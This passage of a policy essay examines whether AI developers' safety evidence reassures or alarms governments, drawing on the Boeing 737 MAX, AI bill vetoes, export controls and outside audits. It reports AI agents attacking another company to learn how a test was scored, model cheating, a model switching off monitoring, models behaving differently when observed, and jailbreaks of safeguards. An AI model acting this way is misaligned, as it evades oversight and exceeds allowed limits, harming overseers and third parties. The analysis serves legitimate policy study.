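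Neither Dai nor the people who replied to him measured how much solving a visible problem changes an official's decision. Researchers could get some evidence by giving one group of officials a report in which a model still helps novices make a virus, and another group the same report with that problem solved. They could ask both groups whether they would permit the model and which other dangers they would want to investigate. Officials who read about the solved problem should be more willing to permit the model, since it is safer. If they also wanted to investigate fewer unrelated dangers, that would be evidence that solving the problem had lulled them.

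## Whether company evidence has reassured or alarmed governments

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on lulling is how officials have responded to companies' safety evidence so far. If lulling is common, we would expect officials to have relaxed after reassuring results, and some to have cited those results as their reason. The best-documented case in which officials relied on a company's assurances and people died comes from aviation.

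### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own employees, known at Boeing as "authorized representatives", check designs on its behalf and represent the agency's interests. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this arrangement failed at Boeing. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

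The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The plane had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require Boeing to share the findings.

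Boeing's staff also influenced how the FAA saw the MCAS software. In 2013 they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours of approving that change, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

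Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had firm orders for 200 planes and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

In 2016 an authorized representative inside the company raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. The chief project engineer told investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken so long to respond.

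The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both times, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered the flight-control software MCAS until the pilots lost control. The FAA let the MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash. It grounded the plane three days after the second, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

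The committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and concealment, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it considered captured. It found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorized representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure". In a later draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much. One party's staff wrote the report, but its most damaging findings are based on Boeing's emails and test records. Indonesian and Ethiopian crash investigators also described the same chain of events.

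Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The law still lets company employees act for the agency, but the agency has to approve them, and companies may not interfere with their work.

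The 737 MAX is strong evidence that relying on a company can kill people, but weaker evidence for lulling in Wei Dai's sense. Boeing won approval partly because the FAA never heard about a test that had gone badly, not because Boeing had solved a problem that worried the FAA. The FAA had the power to refuse approval, which AI regulators in California, New York and the EU lack, but the information that would have justified a refusal never left Boeing.

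### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. As Gluck (2024) explains in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, the bill was meant to stop people using the largest AI models for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It would have made developers liable and created a state board to oversee those models.

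In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mentioned no company's test results. His main objection was that the bill covered only the most expensive and largest models. He thought the law itself could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

Newsom also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it could hold back innovation. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

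This demand for evidence is the closest the veto comes to supporting the lulling argument. An official who acts only on demonstrated dangers will not act on a danger that company tests have missed, even if nobody tells him the models are safe. However, Newsom's message does not show that clean results from AI companies reassured him, and other pressures could explain the veto on their own. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign over the bill, and Gluck reports that OpenAI was among the opponents.

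Economic interest probably mattered too. Newsom begins the argument in his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Supporters of the bill used the same figure to argue against the veto. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide, because so many of the companies are in the state.

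A year later Newsom signed SB 53. His experts' findings on strategic deception may have made him more willing to accept a law, but SB 53 also required much less of companies, so he might have signed it even in 2024.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the plan to vet new models

In early 2025 the US government dropped most of its safety reporting requirements for AI companies. President Biden had ordered companies to test new models and share the results with the government before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Trump revoked this order on the first day of his second term. Three days later he issued a new one that effectively ended the testing requirements.

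Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview changed the administration's attitude. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the model to a small group of companies because it could find and potentially exploit weaknesses in software, MeriTalk reports. The White House soon became more cautious than Anthropic. When the company proposed expanding access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House opposed the plan on security grounds, according to Platformer.

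Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. Tom's Hardware reports that both sides called the meeting "productive". On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would join OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntarily letting the government test their models. The next day Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order that would require models that might create vulnerabilities to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

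In this case, company evidence plausibly alarmed the Trump administration. The administration was hostile to AI regulation and worried about China both before and after Mythos, so neither attitude explains why it turned towards vetting. But a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) says that the testing framework was already being developed before Mythos, so the model may have sped up a policy that some officials already wanted.

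The final policy was much weaker than the approval process for new medicines. Trump signed it on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

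The order also covers only cyber risk. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was mediocre at hacking but inclined to deceive its developer would not qualify. Anthropic's findings made officials more watchful about cyberattacks, but the order does not apply the same scrutiny to loss of control.

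Officials also learned about the danger from a company that chose to restrict its own model. Hatheway objects that safety then depends on which chief executive is in charge, and that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The second objection applies to the order, which gives the government no new power to stop a model it finds dangerous.

### The order to cut off Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary framework, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that had done well in safety tests. The company had just released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to La Nouvelle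 Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026).

Anthropic presented reassuring evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company says that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and that none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

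The government apparently acted because of a narrower method, which Anthropic says was essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company says other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, since earlier that month it had filed confidential plans to sell shares to the public.

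One successful attack can reasonably outweigh thousands of hours of failed ones. But Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible. If its account is right, the new report gave officials little reason to change their minds about the model.

The officials in this case had helped to produce a clean result and were not reassured by it, which appears to count against the idea that company evidence lulls governments. But nobody outside the government knows why it acted, and its letter gave no details of the security concern. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after negotiations between them failed, and GZERO Media reports that many people saw this as retribution for the company's refusal to let the military use Claude without restrictions. The export controls could have been part of the same dispute.

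Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the government lifted the controls by 1 July, still without explaining them. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* says that Mythos returned in a limited capacity once safeguards had been added. If better safeguards persuaded officials, then the company regained permission by fixing a visible problem.

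### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra

Worse evidence has not reliably produced stronger action. GPT-6 Astra caused OpenAI no more trouble than Fable 5 caused Anthropic, although the evidence about Astra was worse. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and trained the public version to refuse advanced requests.

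The release went ahead. Within two weeks Trump had rejected new guardrails for AI, and at the end of the month he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Astra may have contributed to the accord, but the Hugging Face attack and public warnings from the companies' leaders came in the same few months, so the effects of the three cannot be separated.

Officials may have tolerated the rating because OpenAI had restricted the dangerous abilities, which would fit Dai's argument. They may equally have been unwilling to regulate, regardless of the rating. The contrast with Fable 5 at least shows that a company's assessment of danger does not predict how the US government will treat its model.

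### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first widely reported case of a developer's AI agents attacking another company during a safety test. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

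Earlier evidence had been mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged loss of control to be beyond existing systems, but in June METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol frequently cheated. Attacking another company to learn about the scoring was a much more serious form of cheating. METR's warning was public a month before the attack, but no American law required any official to respond to it.

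The July attack also weakened the reassurance that METR had drawn from OpenAI's detection of that cheating. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and its victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company discovered only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible.

Officials reacted more strongly to this attack than to any test result. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, and California's Attorney General later sued the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also investigated OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An FTC official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it, though it may have given the FTC more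 to investigate.

In these cases officials responded to harm that had already happened. Axios notes that OpenAI rewrote its safety rules after the attack, adding stronger monitoring and security. There is no evidence that test results alone would have brought the same changes.

A second incident shows how much the timing of official action can depend on the company. OpenAI learned in August of a breach of an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days later. New York's RAISE Act will give companies only 72 hours to report the incidents it covers.

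### Other explanations for doing little

The table compares the evidence in each AI case with the reasons officials gave. It leaves out Medicare, where the main issue is the delay in reporting.

| Case | What the company's evidence suggested | Official response | Stated reason | Did the evidence plausibly cause the response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | No test result cited in the veto | Veto | Wrong models covered; too little empirical basis; innovation | Probably not |
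| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Serious hacking ability | Opposition to wider access; voluntary vetting | Cybersecurity | Yes, at least in part |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Strong but imperfect safeguards | Export controls, later lifted | National security, without details | Unclear; a reported jailbreak and a political dispute both could have |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | "Critical" cyber risk | Release went ahead; voluntary accord | Trump rejected new guardrails | Unclear |
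| Hugging Face, 2026 | Mixed test results, then an actual attack | Senate inquiry and state lawsuit | The attack | The attack did, but earlier tests did not |

No official in these cases publicly justified inaction by pointing to a clean test. Trump was due to sign the vetting order on 21 May but put it off, and he talked about China when he explained why. He disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). In September, Axios reported him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He did not claim in either remark that the models were safe.

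Competition with China is probably a large part of the explanation. The United States could lose its lead and still face the danger if it slowed its companies down and China did not. But the administration was willing to hold back American models when it saw an immediate threat. It opposed wider access to Mythos and forced Fable 5 offline. Fear of China therefore seems to matter most when the danger looks distant.

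A source told Axios that Trump's AI executive order was delayed mainly because he "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). The order he eventually signed describes his administration as refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". However, Fortune (2026) reports that much of Trump's own political movement favours regulating AI.

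Fortune also gives the most detailed account of the lobbying. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called Trump on the day of the planned signing to object to the order. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, made similar calls. Some of Nextgov's sources said instead that the signing was delayed because several chief executives could not attend.

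The calls probably helped to delay the order by 12 days, but they do not explain why its framework was voluntary. Nextgov describes the version Trump postponed as already voluntary. Even in early May, some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) notes that when Hassett compared vetting to the approval of medicines, it was still unclear whether testing would be mandatory.

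Not all AI companies lobby against restrictions. Axios reports that in July OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to set up a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in capability. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, so a developer worried about its own models has a reason to want rules that apply to everyone.

Lack of capacity is a good explanation for weak scrutiny. Industry sources told the *New York Times* that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had been "sidelined", as Hatheway notes, and politics moves much more slowly than AI. But a staff shortage does not explain why the White House chose to state that its order did not authorise mandatory approval.

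Even if these explanations are right, company evidence may still have lulled some officials. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone have much less reason to want to stay ahead of China, so the argument from competition works best on officials who already consider that risk small. The source who told Axios that Trump hates regulation also dismissed the order as "unnecessary" and "just something doomers wanted", so someone in or near the White House was evidently not very worried. Company test results might have contributed to that view, but so might a general distrust of people who warn about AI, and nothing in the remark points to the tests.

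The veto, the delay and the lawsuits also come from a small number of officials, mostly in one country and under one president. Other governments might respond quite differently to the same evidence. Surveys of public concern do not supply the missing evidence. Hatheway cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54 per cent of respondents were wary of AI, but that figure describes general attitudes to the technology and does not show whether a clean test result would make those people less wary.

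### No direct test of a claim about extinction

These cases all concern accidents, intrusions or the misuse of a model for hacking, and in each one officials could eventually see a crash, a break-in or a demonstration. None of the officials had to decide how to respond to a company's claim that its system would not cause human extinction, so the cases cannot show whether such a claim would falsely reassure them.

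The closest example so far of a political response to company evidence involved expert opinion instead of company test results. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by urging senators to meet about the danger. When Axios reported this, the United States still had no mandatory national framework for AI companies. Congress was considering several proposals, including a Stop Rogue AI Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

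## Outside checks and whether they give false assurance too

Most proposals for making company evidence more trustworthy involve an outside auditor, evaluator or government institute. An outsider can catch a company that misreports its results, and may think of dangers that the company's own staff missed. But officials are likely to trust a clean result more when an outsider has confirmed it, so a weak outside check could give them more false assurance than the company could have given them alone.

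### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart both test advanced models, sometimes before release. Taxpayers, not developers, fund both institutes, but the institutes still need developers' cooperation because neither country has a law requiring companies to hand over unreleased models, and neither institute can block a release.

Government testers can use classified knowledge about hacking and weapons, compare models from rival companies, and study safeguards. AISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, showed how much monitors depend on reading a model's reasoning.

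The American institute, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is poorly equipped to do this kind of work. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, reports that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and less than IFP's figure of $15 million for 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and CAISSI still has no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models, and in August Congress began asking why.

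The White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, according to two former officials. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the agency more prominence and money.

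The White House has chosen a voluntary policy, so a finding that a released model was dangerous would embarrass the people CAISSI's staff now report to. More money would not remove this conflict of interest, but publishing the test results would reduce it, because outsiders could then judge the tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests is not trying to keep it weak.

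### Audits and four levels of assurance

Private auditors could do some of the same work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want them to verify developers' safety claims using non-public information such as training records, the inner workings of models and interviews with staff. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

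The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
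| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

No audit can currently rule out that a developer has hidden something important. Even an AAL-4 audit would rule out deception by the company but not by its model.

Outside evaluators can also get much less time than they consider adequate. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its work and got four, according to WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An official who read only that outside experts had tested Astra's biological abilities would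 not know how little time they had.

Brundage and colleagues propose remedies for several of these problems. Auditors should choose their own measures rather than confirm results on measures the company chose, and their conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. A new body would oversee the auditors, as one already does for American accountants, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

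Many of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or other organisations that assess AI companies, so they would gain from greater demand for audits. They are still frank about how little today's audits can establish.

### Assessors inside companies

Most outside evaluators test a model through a remote connection, without seeing the systems around it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose placing evaluators inside the company, with the same access as employees who do similar work. The evaluators would start by assessing how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what limits it places on those agents, and whether its models are aligned.

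METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. This is good evidence that an outsider with enough access can find weaknesses a company has missed, since Anthropic had strong reason to look for them itself.

The second assessment, which followed the Hugging Face attack, was harder. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the company's infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their report gave the public a much fuller account of the attack, though only after the damage had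 been done.

Continuous access could let assessors find problems earlier. In the Heron example, an assessor inside the company might have learned in May that the model was switching off a monitoring tool, months before any official saw a test result. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors continuously, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access.

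Charnock and colleagues want assessors to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessor would say whether anything removed affected the conclusions. A senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious concerns would go to the board. Assessors would tell the government about particularly serious problems only if the company's own arrangements had failed to deal with them.

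That order leaves the first decision with the people who have the most to lose from a delay. It might work well for a weak monitoring tool that engineers can fix in a week. But if the finding was that a model might escape, an official would need to know while the company was still deciding what to do.

In 2025, METR also reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work in ways that led to catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the reasoning. A review like this can expose a weak argument, but the reviewer depends largely on the evidence the company chose to collect, and nobody outside the company has to act on the result.

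### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before they continue training a model. This requirement would apply early enough to address Korzekwa's objection that a dangerous system might cause harm before it is released. It would also make a company stop when the evidence is poor, because the company would have to show that continuing was safe. Under current American law, a company can continue unless someone shows that there is a problem.

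The value of the requirement depends on who decides whether a safety case is good enough. If the developer decides, the safety case is just another company document. A government agency would need people who can find the flaws quickly. Six part-time reviewers took three months to review Google DeepMind's safety case, and DeepMind had expected its argument to cover only the models released over about four months.

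The table compares the checks described so far.

| Check | Access | Who pays | What it can find | Who must act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute in Britain or the US | Models that developers agree to share | Taxpayers | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Nobody |
| Private audit | Whatever the contract allows | Often the developer | False claims and broken commitments | The developer, unless a law says otherwise |
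| Assessor inside the company | Internal systems, staff and documents | Not settled; METR takes no payment from developers | Weak monitoring and unsafe internal use | Senior staff, then the board |
| Review of a risk report | The report and its supporting evidence | METR takes no payment from developers | Gaps in the argument | The developer |
| Safety case before training | Whatever the reviewer can demand | The developer, at least for writing it | Missing evidence and doubtful assumptions | Whoever can stop the training |

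### What is mandatory and what is voluntary

The EU's Code of Practice normally requires developers to use an external evaluator if they can find a qualified one. The closest US equivalent is Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with their duties under the relevant section of the law (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). One of those duties is to publish a safety framework that explains how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk.

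A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, not whether its models are dangerous, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Auditors would still catch a company that ignored its own promises, something California can punish but has no routine way to discover.

SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws on auditors that Newsom signed in September, don't require any audits. They could still help if the state later adopts his November recommendation to require independent testing, because it would already have a way to recognise qualified auditors.

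The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes a one-page document in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) promise "four layers of controls and audits". These include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Trump called the standards "morally binding". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they are helping to write the rules for their own audits.

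Australia plans to go further. On 10 November its government announced that developers of the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and keep security controls throughout development. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". There is no draft law yet, nor any definition of which models would be covered, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In July the government expected to introduce its AI standards bill in early 2027, as Information Age's *govt to introduce ai data centre laws in policy pivot* reported.

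Under the Australian plan, a public body would carry out the evaluations and a regulator could punish a company that refused access. That would remove the dependence on voluntary access that limits AISI and CAISSI. Australia's computer society asked where the skilled people would come from, which is a fair question because the government would be competing with the developers to hire them.

Of these plans, only Hungary's would clearly give outsiders both early access and the power to act on what they found. Its October discussion paper suggests a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could join a company's work during development and testing. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that they could slow down or stop a model they judged too risky. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* adds that the paper would require independent evaluators inside leading developers.

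The paper is informal and not binding. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, was still urging other EU countries to move beyond studies and declarations. Mandatory checks have some wider support. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. But few developers of advanced AI are based in the EU, and the experts would need to work where the models are trained.

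### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on how to make outside checks honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so a firm that reported bad news risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, of a different system.

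The trial covered 473 plants, and about half kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers changed three things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements without warning.

In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

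Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. They recorded 7 per cent of plants as breaking the limit for particles such as soot, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than character.

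The plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the largest polluters. The plants had good reason to respond because Gujarat's regulator could shut them down. The trial cannot show how much each reform contributed because the researchers introduced them together.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a similar payment system for AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, and assessors would have to rotate between companies. A contribution of 0.05 per cent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, but an industry group would convene the founding members, so developers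 could still influence who counted as qualified.

Random assignment and independent payment would probably make AI assessors' reports more honest, but they would not reveal dangers that the assessors' tests cannot detect. This limits the comparison with Gujarat, because pollution has a true level that a second team can measure with the same kind of instrument. If an AI assessor reports that a model never tried to escape in 300 trials, a second team can run another 300 and get the same result. Both teams could be honest and still miss the danger if the model recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

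### Whether outsiders add enough evidence

In the earlier example of a test that catches half of dangerous models, a clean result lowered the chance of danger from 10 to 5.8 per cent. Suppose the company ran that test, and an outside assessor then runs an equally accurate one and also gets a clean result. If the two tests' errors are independent, the chance falls again, to 3.3 per cent. If the assessor has effectively repeated the company's test and would always get the same answer, the chance stays at 5.8 per cent.

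An official who assumed the second test was independent would therefore underestimate the danger by nearly half. The false assurance comes from counting the same evidence twice, even though the outside tester has not misled anyone about its result. This mistake is easy to make when a system card lists several organisations without explaining how their methods differed.

Assessors have reasons to be less independent than they look. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate the terms of an evaluation. WFAE also describes a conflict of interest in Anthropic's first continuing embedded partnership, announced in mid-September. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which also helps sell Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses. Neither company's press release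 addressed this conflict.

Working inside a company also puts pressure on auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to join staff drinks, make friends and find it harder to criticise. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Boeing's authorized representatives show that such pressure can be real, although they were Boeing's own employees, and an outside assessor would have another employer to return to.

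Embedded assessors may also affect the model's behaviour. In August 2026 the research nonprofit Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, even when the task is the same. With people who appeared to work for AI companies, models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, but an assessor using an employee's account might see slightly better behaviour than the public would. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

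Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that random samples of past behaviour don't help people anticipate new problems. To assess the risk of loss of control, officials would need both samples of ordinary use, which show whether a problem already exists, and deliberate tests, which might reveal one before it does any harm.

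Assessors have good answers to the charge that they add little. METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers, and it discloses that access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Several evaluators have adopted common rules for disclosing their working conditions and conflicts of interest, which is how the public learned about SecureBio's four days. Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear power, banking and meat production all use on-site inspection, and suggest vetting assessors' staff and making them wait before taking a job at a company they assessed.

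The best answer to the concern that outside checks also give false assurance is that they have found weaknesses. METR found previously unknown ones at Anthropic with one person working for three weeks, so the problem may be that there is too little outside checking. Disclosure alone won't give assessors more time or access, but a legal right of entry would, because a company could no longer respond to an unwelcome assessor by ending the arrangement.

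### The complaint that assessors have an ideological stake

Some officials and executives distrust evaluators for almost the opposite reason. They associate evaluators with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of effort into reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Someone who has spent a career on that danger might be too ready to see it, and might also gain influence if governments took it seriously.

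*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at METR have faced this criticism, along with complaints about personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A former Anthropic employee has also moved to METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well placed to evaluate its models.

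These replies answer part of the complaint. The timing makes it less likely that Christiano's seat influenced the investigation, but people in a small community can share assumptions even when nobody has a financial conflict. Assessors may be too lenient because they are close to developers, or too alarmed because they fear extinction. These biases won't necessarily cancel out, because they could affect different findings.

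The assessors' findings are better evidence of whether they are biased than their friendships are. If they always exaggerated danger, METR would be unlikely to have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Redwood exists largely because of the fear that AI might do this kind of thing, so his statement runs against the bias critics would expect.

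Hiring assessors with different views would help more than excluding everyone who worries about extinction. Defence contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients and have no obvious link to the movement. But they have commercial interests, and an assessor who considers loss of control absurd might not test for it thoroughly.

### Whether companies could prove safety in time

OpenAI's proposal assumes that developers can make a convincing safety case. Some safety researchers doubt that any company could do this for extinction-level risk within the next few years. They mean a "high-assurance" case for systems that outperform the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. A typical target might be a less than 0.25 per cent chance that the company causes an existential catastrophe over its lifetime.

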